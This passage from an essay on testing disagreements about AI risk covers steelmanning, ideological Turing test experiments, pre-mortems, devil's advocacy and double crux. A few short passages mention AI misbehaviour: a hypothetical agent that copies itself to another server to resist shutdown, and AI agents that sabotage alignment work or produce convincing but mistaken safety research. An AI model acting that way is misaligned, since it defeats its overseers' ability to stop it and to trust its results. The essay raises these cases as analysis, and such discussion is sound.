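Crediting someone with a stronger argument than they made can also harm their critic. Aikin and Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), call an improved misrepresentation an "iron man". In their example, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, had correctly said that he did. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes fell overall under Reagan. That claim was easier to defend, but Cantor had not made it, and it made Stahl look as if she had her facts wrong. Similarly, suppose a skeptic claims that AI can't do a certain task,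 and a researcher shows a system doing it. If someone else then explains that the skeptic "really" meant the system would be unreliable, the researcher appears to have attacked a straw man.

Steelmanning can also be condescending. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Benny Smith describes people who announce that they are steelmanning a claim in a tone that implies it is crazy and that its believers need help finding a sane reason for it. Smith suggests looking for the opposing argument one *agrees with most*, instead of the "strongest" one, as a reminder that nobody judges strength perfectly. This is more polite, but it doesn't make the test harder. An author will tend to agree most with an objection that shares their assumptions, and those assumptions may be where the scenario is wrong.

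The other common failure is to spend a long time on a claim that nobody holds. Aikin and Casey advise against repairing an argument that is unlikely to be relevant or successful even once repaired, or that would take too long to repair. For example, a professor who turns every stray remark into a serious objection won't have time to finish teaching Descartes. An author who has refuted only objections of their own making can't claim to have answered the skeptics, though such objections may be correct and can be worth answering. One commenter on *in favor of steelmanning* asks why people don't look up a stronger version that someone has already written. For most objections to AI scenarios, that would be quicker and probably better.

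### Two strong versions of "AI is only a tool"

People often reply to scenarios like the four-step one by saying "AI is only a tool." As stated, the objection is weak, since people lose control of tools such as cars every day. There are at least two ways to strengthen it.

The slow-adoption version is about who deploys AI systems and how quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. If diffusion takes decades, people will see many small failures before AI runs anything vital, and they can write rules, demand better products or stop buying. This challenges the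 fourth step, society's failure to respond in time. It is a much weaker objection to the first step, because a company can automate its own research without persuading other organizations to adopt its AI.

The no-goals version holds that training teaches a system to give the kinds of output its trainers reward. The system may work on a task for days, but its aim comes from the user's instructions and ends with the task, so it has no purpose of its own to pursue against its makers. This version disputes the second step, the unintended goals, and whether it is right doesn't depend on how quickly law firms adopt AI.

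The scenario's author gave the whole chain a probability of 7%. If the slow-adoption version persuades someone to cut the last step from 50% to 10%, the total falls to 1.4%. The skeptic who gave the second step only 5%, and so arrived at 0.7%, may have been persuaded by the no-goals version. An author who combines both objections in one imaginary skeptic gets 0.14%, and may then spend weeks arguing against an estimate that no actual skeptic has given.

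Narayanan may well hold only one of them. A commenter on *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* reads him as expecting general AI to take longer than others think, and to arrive only after people have used AI widely, but not as expecting AI to stay narrow and tool-like forever. Someone with that view might lower their estimate for the first step as well as the fourth, and could accept the second. The commenter also reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. A skeptic who relies on the no-goals version has no reason to care about that assistant, but should worry if researchers find a system pursuing something nobody asked for.

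The two versions also need different replies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but that AI could still be a different kind of thing from earlier technologies. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from slow adoption that AI systems will have no goals of their own, but it doesn't answer the slow-adoption version, which requires only that society have enough time to respond, whatever kind of thing AI is.

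### Repair the argument or ask the person?

Strengthening an opponent's argument helps to test a claim, but to understand a disagreement it is better to ask the other person for their own version. The four-step scenario's author should try to build both versions of "only a tool" and lower the probability of the second or fourth step if they hold up, even if no living skeptic believes them. To find out why a particular skeptic says 1%, the quickest way is to ask her which step she doubts. An author who guesses might show her experiments on unintended goals when she was thinking about law firms.

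One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *in favor of steelmanning* distrusts rules of this kind. He compares a good conversation to riding a skateboard, where it doesn't help to stop periodically and decide which way to lean. That is probably true of live conversation, where people switch between understanding and steelmanning from one sentence to the next. The objection matters less for someone testing a written scenario, who can do the two at different times. The post recommends trying to understand the other person while they are in the room, and steelmanning in private afterwards. This order also helps the scenario's author because the skeptic may already have tried the obvious repairs to her argument and can explain why she gave them up.

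## Can people state the other side's case convincingly?

When an author asks a skeptic which step of a scenario she doubts, the author may misunderstand her answer without realizing it, and she may be too polite to correct a clumsy summary. An ideological Turing test is a stricter check because the judges are people who actually hold her view.

### Caplan's challenge to Krugman

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed the test in June 2011 on the economics site Econlib. He was replying to an interview with Paul Krugman, a liberal economist. Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think, because they pay attention, but that fierce opponents of Keynesian economics can't explain the Keynesian case for government spending in a slump.

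Caplan thought the opposite was true among academics. He wrote that nobody could get a doctorate in economics from Princeton without learning some Keynesian theory, but that it was easy to get one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. He proposed an experiment in which he would join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, and liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet money that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

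The five real liberals matter as much as the questions, because without them nobody could say whether fooling 60% of voters was a good result. Voters who could only guess would pick Caplan as the impostor one time in six, so he would be indistinguishable from a liberal if about 83% of them picked someone else.

One commenter pointed out that Caplan had cut the opening words of Krugman's remark, "In my experience with these things", which made it sound more sweeping than it was. Another thought that Krugman's usual target was a rival school of economists rather than conservatives in general. If they were right, Caplan slightly misstated Krugman's view when proposing his test of how well people can state opposing views.

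Bloggers tried the idea within days, without the chat room. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had written a set of liberal arguments reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He thought this was partly because readers knew who he was and partly because he had used little aggressive rhetoric. A commenter on Econlib complained that other early entries were not Turing tests because their writers had signed them.

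Psychologists had run a similar experiment four decades earlier. Caplan quotes Clark McCauley's account of it in *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, on Bet On It. In 1972 Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported the Vietnam War (hawks) and others who opposed it (doves) to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements meant to represent their own side. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements by doves as too extreme, and 11 of 40 by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 by hawks and 8 of 40 by fellow doves.

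Each side exaggerated the other's views, but McCauley calls the exaggeration "neither large nor consistent". The hawks rejected more than a quarter of the statements other hawks had written for them. Anyone who looked only at the 16 rejected statements would have thought the doves much worse at stating the other side's case than they were.

### Two ways to keep score

Voters in Caplan's test guess which writers are genuine, whereas the students in 1972 said whether they agreed with a statement. Later researchers have used both methods and called both ideological Turing tests, although a writer can pass one and fail the other.

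A supporter of vaccines who has to write as an opponent might write a rambling paragraph about a cousin whose arm became magnetic after the injection. Readers who oppose vaccines may well believe that she is one of them, since they have met people like that, and still think her argument is silly. She would then pass a test in which readers guess who is an impostor, but fail one in which they say whether they agree with the argument. A second writer says that people should be free to decide what goes into their own bodies. Most opponents of vaccines would agree, but readers looking for an impostor might find the sentence too neat, so he could still fail the guessing test.

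William Stoddard, a commenter on Caplan's post, gave the example of Ken MacLeod, a science fiction writer and avowed Trotskyist whose libertarian characters argue so well that the Libertarian Futurist Society gave two of his novels its annual award. Judges who knew MacLeod's name wouldn't mistake him for a libertarian in a guessing test, but libertarians evidently liked the case he wrote for their side.

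Judges can also agree with a statement because almost everyone does. People who worry about AI and most skeptics would both give high marks to "AI systems sometimes behave in ways their makers didn't intend." A judge can't tell from that statement whether the writer understands why one group expects a catastrophe and the other doesn't.

### Can readers spot an impostor?

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, describes an experiment by Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols. In 2019 they asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers had to pretend to belong to the other party, and they paid a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Then 746 other Democrats and Republicans each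 read 16 statements and marked them real or fake, earning up to $4 for correct answers.

Democratic and Republican readers did no better than chance at telling real members of their own party from opponents pretending to be members. Readers who felt sure of an answer were no more likely to be right. Readers in general tended to believe what they read, so they marked too many statements as real. Asking them to find one impostor among six, as Caplan had proposed, would have stopped them from accepting every statement as real.

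On average, writers predicted about correctly how many readers they would convince, but those who expected to do well were hardly more likely to succeed than those who expected to fail. An author's confidence that they could pass for a skeptic is therefore poor evidence that they could.

The fakes did differ from the genuine statements. Nichols trained several statistical models to tell them apart, and most did no better than chance. But one, a form of regression that picks out the most useful features of a text, was right about 70% of the time, and adding a language model called BERT improved on that. The readers had missed a difference, though it could have been a habit of style rather than a mistake about politics.

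In May 2024 the researchers also gave 48 of the statements to GPT-4, which classified even more of them as genuine than people had. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so this result is weak evidence of how well an AI judge would do today.

### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

Brand, Brady and Stafford used the other scoring method in *The Ideological Turing Test*, a 2025 paper that shares its title with Caplan's post. They recruited 600 people in the UK, 100 from each side of disputes about veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them.

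The researchers set two pass marks in advance. An imitation passed the absolute mark if someone on the side it imitated rated it "agree" or "strongly agree". It passed the relative mark if its rating matched the average rating, rounded to the nearest whole number, that people gave to genuine arguments from their own side.

| Writers and the side they imitated | Average for genuine arguments | Average for imitations | Passed absolute mark | Passed relative mark |
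|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

The imitations came close to the genuine arguments, particularly on veganism. The gaps were largest on vaccines, but even there they were well under one point. The pass mark was the genuine average, which plenty of genuine arguments must also fall below, so the 54% pass rate is better than it may look.

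Vegans seem to do badly on the absolute mark only because non-vegans are lukewarm about *any* argument for eating meat. Non-vegans gave genuine arguments for eating meat an average of 4.49, and arguments for veganism 4.55. The relative mark corrects for this, but because 4.49 rounds down to 4, a vegan could pass with an argument that non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with, which is hard to call a convincing statement of their case.

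The researchers also put the texts into the first person and removed insults before anyone rated them. For example, one writer's remark about "idiots" who think a vaccine will make them magnetic became a statement that "I" will become magnetic. This editing was reasonable in a study of whether people know the other side's reasons, but in a guessing test it would have removed the best clues. The study therefore can't show that these writers would have passed for opponents in conversation.

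People who passed thought better of their opponents, but the size of the difference depended on the pass mark. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute mark rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. With the relative mark, the figures were 58% and 56%. Most of the larger gap probably arose because vegans, who have more reason to think the other side immoral, failed the absolute mark far more often. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant.

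Neither experiment settles the argument between Caplan and Krugman, because neither tested economists. But Brand, Brady and Stafford found no evidence that either side of a dispute was better at imitation once they had allowed for the lukewarm non-vegans. They had thought vegans and vaccine refusers might have an advantage, because people in a minority hear the majority's view all the time, and a commenter on Caplan's post had expected the same.

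Mastroianni and colleagues mention a contrary result from Mike Yeomans's *The Straw Man Effect*, which found that people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the US health insurance law. They suggest that the results may differ because of the issue, or because listing arguments may be harder than writing a whole statement. The difficulty of listing arguments is not enough to explain the difference by itself, since the British participants also listed arguments and did fairly well. The issue seems a likelier cause. Most Americans hear every week what Democrats and Republicans stand for, but far fewer could say why someone might object to a particular insurance rule.

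If that is right, disputes about AI risk are probably more like the dispute over Obamacare than like party politics. Many AI experts in the 2025 survey mentioned earlier hadn't heard of instrumental convergence, an idea that researchers worried about AI risk use constantly, so they could hardly imitate arguments that rely on it.

### Does pretending change the pretender?

In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, David Gamba, Daniel Romero and Grant Schoenebeck tested whether taking the test makes people less hostile. They had 203 US students argue about subjects such as abortion and mask rules. 153 students debated in pairs by anonymous text chat for 25 minutes, and 50 wrote essays. The two students in each debate agreed on the issue, but one had to pretend to disagree. Fellow students then judged who was pretending and who had argued better. To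 earn the main bonus, a student had to win on both counts.

Students who debated for the other side felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, by 0.26 on a standardised scale immediately afterwards and 0.37 about two weeks later. Those who wrote an essay for the other side warmed by 0.45 at first, but the effect was gone by the follow-up. These results don't establish that debating has a more lasting effect than writing, because only 13 of the 25 students who wrote for the other side answered the follow-up survey, the essays came in a later term, soon after the 2024 presidential election, and the differences in warmth between the groups were not statistically significant.

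The students who fooled the judges didn't change more than those who were caught. So if the exercise does reduce hostility, the benefit seems to come from trying, and a scenario's author could get it without fooling the judges. Feeling warmer towards skeptics may make them easier to work with, but it isn't evidence of whether they are right.

### What does a pass prove?

The experiments give little support, at least for short written tests, to the claim that passing is a sign of understanding the opposing ideology "on a deep level". That claim appears in *Ideological Turing Tests*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers.

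As a reader of Experimental History explained, one reason is that nobody can tell whether a Republican wrote the sentence "I am a Republican", because anyone can type it, and a paragraph is not very different. The judges in Turing's original test and in Caplan's could ask questions. Later experimenters made the test much easier by dropping the questions, presumably because live interviews with hundreds of people are expensive. Someone who knows that Republicans favour low taxes and secure borders can write 100 words without knowing how a thoughtful Republican would defend either position.

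How much a pass should count depends on how often people pass *without* understanding. Suppose that 50% of writers who understand the other side pass a short test, and 45% of writers who only know its slogans do. A pass then raises the odds that a writer understands by a factor of

$$\frac{0.50}{0.45} \approx 1.1,$$

which is almost nothing. Suppose that after an hour of questions 45% of the first group and 9% of the second still pass. Now the factor is

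$$\frac{0.45}{0.09} = 5.$$

Fewer people pass the harder test, and passing it is much stronger evidence of understanding. These numbers are invented, and the real values are unknown because neither experiment measured understanding separately.

Some evidence suggests that passing a short test depends little on understanding the other side. If it depended on understanding, people who spend time with the other side should pass more often. Mastroianni and colleagues looked at whether writers had friends and family in the other party or lived in a state it dominated. These things made a difference of at most five percentage points. Brand, Brady and Stafford predicted that people who read about an issue, or discussed it with those who disagreed, would do better, but these people did not. Nearly everyone may already understand these disputes so well that more exposure adds nothing. But Republicans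 were also no better than Democrats at spotting people posing as Republicans, which suggests that the statements were too short for inside knowledge to help.

The agreement method also doesn't test whether people know the best opposing argument, a limit Brand, Brady and Stafford chose deliberately. They asked what an opponent might say because they think open-mindedness lies in knowing the variety of reasons people have. That is a good defence for research on polarisation. "I am scared of needles" is a true account of why some people avoid vaccines, and a doctor should know it, but it contains no argument about whether vaccines are safe. Likewise, a scenario's author could learn to sound like a typical AI skeptic, who may simply find the whole subject far-fetched, without ever meeting the objection that would refute the scenario.

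Failing the test doesn't prove much either. Several commenters on Caplan's post thought that impostors would give themselves away by a lack of conviction, however well they knew the arguments. Judges may also mistake a real believer for an impostor if they don't know the best arguments for the position. The economist David Friedman recalled defending the conservative presidential candidate Barry Goldwater in 1964 to a stranger who had plainly never heard the arguments before, couldn't answer them, and finally asked whether Friedman was joking.

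Mastroianni and colleagues accept that longer answers and live questions might expose more impostors, but they warn that genuine partisans may also struggle to write 1,000 convincing words, that judges may not know what to ask, and that everybody may start to look suspicious under questioning. These are good reasons to question genuine believers alongside the impostors. If both groups do equally badly, the results will show that questioning didn't help the judges tell them apart.

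### Testing people who disagree about AI

Writers on AI risk often recommend the ideological Turing test, and Bensinger thinks it matters more than steelmanning. Controlled tests are harder to find. GreaterWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests*, a list of forum posts, includes 2015 results from a test on vegetarianism, a 2018 report on a trial game, and a November 2025 attempt to state the case for effective altruism. The entry closest to AI risk is one person's 2024 guess at the vision of Conjecture, an AI safety company. No title on the list describes a scored test between people who worry about AI and people who don't. In a related exercise, the two camps in the 2023 collaboration summarised each other's arguments.

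A good test would start from a specific view. The label "AI skeptic" covers both the slow-adoption and the no-goals versions of "only a tool", so a judge who holds one might reject a perfect imitation of the other. Suppose the organisers choose the no-goals view and recruit ten researchers who hold it, along with ten worried researchers to imitate them.

The organisers should add ten more impostors who know very little. They could give them a one-page summary of the no-goals view and an hour to study it. If this group passes as often as the worried researchers, the test is too easy for a pass to mean much. None of the experiments above included such a group, and adding one would cost little.

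The judges should hold the no-goals view themselves and know its literature, to avoid repeating the mistake of Friedman's stranger. They should ask questions that published essays don't answer. For example, a judge might describe an AI agent that copied itself to a second server to finish a job after its operators tried to shut it down, and ask whether this refutes the skeptic's position. Someone who knows only the slogan will probably repeat that AI is a tool, while someone who understands the view might say that the agent was still pursuing the user's task, and that they would start to worry if it went on protecting itself after the task was over. A slow-adoption skeptic would give a different answer, perhaps that no bank would buy such a product until somebody fixed it.

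Judges could also catch impostors by their vocabulary. One commenter answered Caplan's post with the single word "Shibboleth", the biblical password that exposed outsiders because they mispronounced it. A worried researcher posing as a skeptic might write "misaligned" where a skeptic would write "buggy", but that slip may have nothing to do with how well the researcher understands the skeptic's case. The organisers could ask each judge which answer gave the impostor away, and then count separately the impostors caught by a word and those caught by an argument. They should also hide names and avoid questions about past work, because the field is small and experts may recognise one another.

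Language models create a newer problem, because anyone taking a written test at home can now ask one what a skeptic would say. A pass might then not show that the writer understands the skeptic's case. Mastroianni and colleagues collected their statements before ChatGPT existed, while Gamba and colleagues let students use language models to prepare. A supervised interview avoids this problem, and the organisers could transcribe it so that voices and faces don't influence the judges.

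Each judge could read two transcripts, one genuine and one by an impostor, and say which is genuine. Guessing would then be right half the time, and a judge's habit of believing everyone would not affect the score. The test needs many judgments. If judges are right in 12 cases out of 20, that could easily be luck, since guessers would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. If they are right in 120 out of 200, guessers would do at least that well only about three times in a thousand. Twenty judges who each read ten pairs would be enough, so long as the pairs include many different impostors.

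The same judges could then rate how far they agree with each answer, and say whether it included the argument they consider most important. This last score would add a measure that Brand, Brady and Stafford left out. An impostor who fools the judges without mentioning that argument has learned to sound like a skeptic but still doesn't know the main objection to the scenario.

The organisers should also have skeptics imitate worried researchers. Davis objected to making critics prove their understanding before they speak, but nobody would have to take this test before criticising a scenario. It would be most useful to people who already claim to understand the other side and think it mistaken. If worried researchers can pass as skeptics under questioning but skeptics can't pass as worried researchers, the skeptics should read more before they dismiss the scenario. If both can pass, they can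 stop accusing each other of ignorance and look for the evidence they disagree about.

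## Does imagining failure in advance expose weak points?

A test like that would take dozens of people to run. A pre-mortem takes one team, some paper and an hour or two. The cognitive psychologist Gary Klein devised it for teams about to start a project, and described the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007):

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
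3. For a few minutes, the members each write down every reason they can think of, working alone. They include things they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager. They keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why, whereas in most risk reviews they list what might go wrong. In one session at a very large company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. It seems unlikely that anyone would volunteer that at an ordinary planning meeting.

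### Why assume failure and write alone?

Klein thinks that many projects fail because people who see a problem keep quiet while there is still time to fix it. Naming a flaw can look disloyal, but in a pre-mortem the leader tells the team to assume the project has failed, and everyone has the job of explaining why. Process Excellence Network quotes Klein as saying that a person who finds a flaw is then "pulling in the same direction as everyone else". McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's kickoff meetings as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful. That pressure often keeps newcomers quiet, but in this meeting they could impress people by finding a fault.

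People write down their reasons before anyone speaks, so they can't simply agree with the manager. Klein describes a team building software for planning military air campaigns. One member, silent through a long kickoff meeting, wrote that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers then admitted that they had already built a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. People still read their reasons aloud, though, so someone who thinks the manager is the problem may leave that off the list.

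### Does it produce better reasons or just more of them?

Klein's article cites only one piece of research, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality, so, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, they didn't show that people identified reasons more correctly.

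Other writers have stretched the claim further. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping clinic patients stop smoking, describes the 30% as a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, as if the exercise helped people predict what will happen. Listing more reasons for failure doesn't necessarily make a team more accurate. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons, four of them real dangers. With 30% more it lists thirteen, but if the three new ones are far-fetched, it has a longer list to read and has still found only four dangers.

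A later experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes in detail, did measure quality. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes, using either a pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They also identified more of the surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise. This is much better evidence than the 30% figure, but the sample was small, with only about 20 teams.

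### Lower confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The students worked under one of five conditions, including a pre-mortem, a general critique, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

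Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, added a group that imagined success. They showed 53 students a university's security-breach plan, which gave everyone five days to change their password. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had worked or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, it made no significant difference whether people did the pre-mortem alone or in a group.

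Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If a plan's true chance of success is 60%, a team that lowers its estimate from 90% to 65% becomes more accurate, while a team that lowers it from 60% to 35% becomes less accurate. These experiments can't show which of these happened, because nobody carried out the plans. Teams may also lower their confidence too far, since psychologists have repeatedly found that people who explain how an imagined event came about then think it more likely. A pre-mortem involves that kind of explanation, so some of the lost confidence may come from explaining the failure rather than from anything the team discovered.

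### Better decisions

Gallop and Bischoff's teams made better plans on paper. In a small trial with 52 army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls in timed field exercises when they used a pre-mortem than when they used the standard military review, and planning took no longer. However, few of the game development teams described earlier simplified their designs after identifying complexity as a risk.

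The largest experiments are also discouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined doing badly and explained why. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told which kind, or skipped this step. The pre-mortem reduced confidence, but people tended to blame their imagined failures on bad luck or the weather instead of their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to try to improve their results, such as by doing research or changing a prediction.

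In experiments, people who assumed failure gave more reasons for it and became less confident. The evidence that this improves decisions is thinner and comes from teams with a plan they could change. A person forecasting the next ten years of AI is in some ways more like someone predicting basketball results than like those teams, and will probably find it easier to blame a future forecasting error on an unexpected war than on a bad argument.

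### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

An older way to get objections is to appoint someone to make them. The Catholic Church instituted the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. It abolished the traditional post in 1983 but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who really did think Mother Teresa was a fraud, to argue against her.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether a critic's sincerity matters. In an experiment she recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people in groups of four discussed by computer how much to award an injured person. All of them favoured a low sum, and the messages they received were prewritten. In some groups everyone seemed to agree, in some one person seemed to sincerely want a high award, and in others the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The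 dissenter's arguments were identical, but people who faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more arguments for their own position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to make devil's advocacy more effective. In one version, the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. Even so, people who had faced an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions to a management problem. Nemeth suspects that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because there is no point in trying to change an actor's mind.

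Devil's advocates may still be useful. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite reviews which found that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, though they note that the improvement may come from the added structure. Nemeth measured individuals' thoughts and solutions, which may not predict what a group decides. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model playing devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under some conditions. A model may be better suited to the role than people, who often struggle to argue for things they don't believe.

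An experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggests that real disagreement helps groups make better decisions. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and groups had to combine it to identify the best candidate. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate rarely found the right one. Groups that began by disagreeing did so significantly more often, even when every member had started with a wrong choice. A skeptic would therefore be worth inviting even if their estimate of AI risk were badly wrong.

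A pre-mortem can produce either sincere or acted dissent. The man worried about laptops sincerely thought the project was impractical, and the exercise gave him an excuse to say so. If nobody on a team has doubts, the members can only pretend to have them, and Nemeth's results suggest that this will change few minds. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommended a more laborious method for groups whose members all agree. After choosing a stock, the investment firm Finchwood Capital has people spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong, and then answer questions about what they wrote. Nemeth called this "about as close as you could get" to a real dissenter.

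### Running it in both directions

Klein's method looks for the ways a plan could fail. In a dispute over a forecast, each side has something to explain. Imagine that it is 2036. An author who expected an AI catastrophe by then has to explain why nothing of the kind has happened, and might write:

- AI systems wrote code and proposed experiments very quickly, but the experiments still needed scarce chips and months of computing, so automated research sped up progress much less than expected.
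- Unwanted goals did appear, but in weak systems that pursued them clumsily. Companies learned to find them years before they had a system that could do serious damage.
- I assumed that a system good at long tasks would have lasting aims of its own. It didn't, and I had no good evidence that it would.

The last reason is the hardest to write because the fault lies in the author's reasoning. Given what Gandhi and colleagues found, it may be wise to require everyone to give at least one reason of this kind.

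A skeptic has to assume that the catastrophe has happened, and might write:

- Companies used several safeguards, and all of them failed for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that many safety techniques may share ways of failing. If three safeguards each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time, independently, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. If they always fail together, it is once in ten.
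- Companies had AI systems do the safety research. The results looked convincing and contained a mistake that neither people nor other systems noticed.
- I expected businesses to take decades to adopt AI, which was true of the first systems they installed. After that, suppliers could replace an old model with a far more capable one overnight, and nobody had to decide to adopt anything.

The two exercises differ in difficulty. If a project fails, its plan has failed, but someone who gave a catastrophe a 20% chance already expected a quiet 2036 and has little to explain. That person would learn more by assuming that a *step* they thought likely, such as automated AI research, never happened. A skeptic who gave the catastrophe a 1% chance would have much more to explain if it happened. A quiet 2036 might also mean only that the catastrophe is late, so the author should say whether each reason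 for the quiet makes catastrophe less likely or merely postpones it.

Both people should write down their probabilities before they start, and afterwards say which reason justified any change. Otherwise they may just be responding to a vivid story. Each doing the exercise in both directions would help, though the two effects may not cancel out, because in Keysor and colleagues' experiment only imagined failure reliably moved confidence away from the control group's.

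People who run a pre-mortem can't be sure that their list includes the reasons that matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* tested whether language models could predict which factual questions would divide their own forecasts. One of the prompts was a pre-mortem in which the consensus had proved too high or too low. For one basketball game, a model predicted that its forecasts would divide over free throws, but they actually differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. Across 59 games and 15 public events, the predictions matched the real disagreements less well than a random shuffle would. The study pooled the answers to several prompts, so the pre-mortem may have done better than the other prompts. People may also be better at this than the models were.

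### Pre-mortems of AI safety plans

It is hard to find a documented case of a team applying Klein's procedure to its own AI safety plan. The nearest thing is probably *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which examines a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. It describes three ways the plan could fail. The agents could sabotage the work, they and their human colleagues could fail to find a solution and know it, or they could produce convincing but mistaken research, as the skeptic imagined above. The paper sets the first two aside and argues that the third could happen even without them, leaving people wrongly confident that the next system is safe.

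*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a "pre-mortem-like exercise" in which a person proposes a way to make advanced AI safe, looks for a critical flaw, and then proposes something better. This trains people to criticise plans, but a person checking their own proposal has the same blind spots as when they made it. *What would a pre-mortem for the long-termist project look like*, a thread on the same forum, concerns the wider movement to protect the distant future. One participant imagined that the movement had grown too fast and drifted from its values, and put the chance of this at perhaps 5%. The same person wondered how detailed a list of possible failures could get before it became too complicated to be useful.

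## How do you find a question that would change both sides' minds?

A pre-mortem can produce dozens of reasons why a forecast might fail, and most of them won't matter to the other side. Suppose the four-step scenario's author spends a month showing that computer chips will stay plentiful. A skeptic who doubts that AI systems will have unintended goals will be no more worried. To avoid wasting that month, they need to find a crux they share.

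### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a conversation technique called "double crux". In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second statement they also disagree about, perhaps that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The statement has to be a crux for both of them, meaning that the supporter would give up on uniforms if it were false and the opponent would accept them if it were true.

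The search goes roughly like this:

1. They define their terms and choose a specific case. It is easier to discuss whether Steve should have said hello by the elevator yesterday than whether he should be more sociable.
2. Each lists their own cruxes alone, and then they compare lists.
3. They imagine the shared crux settled each way, and check that they really would change their minds.
4. If it is still too vague to investigate, they look for a crux of the crux, and continue until they reach something they can research or test.

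CFAR counts finding the crux as progress even before anyone knows the answer, because the two people now agree about what the answer would imply. Looking for the crux also saves time, because people know their own beliefs better than their opponents do and can say early on that a point is irrelevant to them. *Double Crux* gives the example of Alice, who wants more money for space exploration, and Bob, who calls it a decadent waste. The post suggests they ask what they would need to know about the universe to decide.

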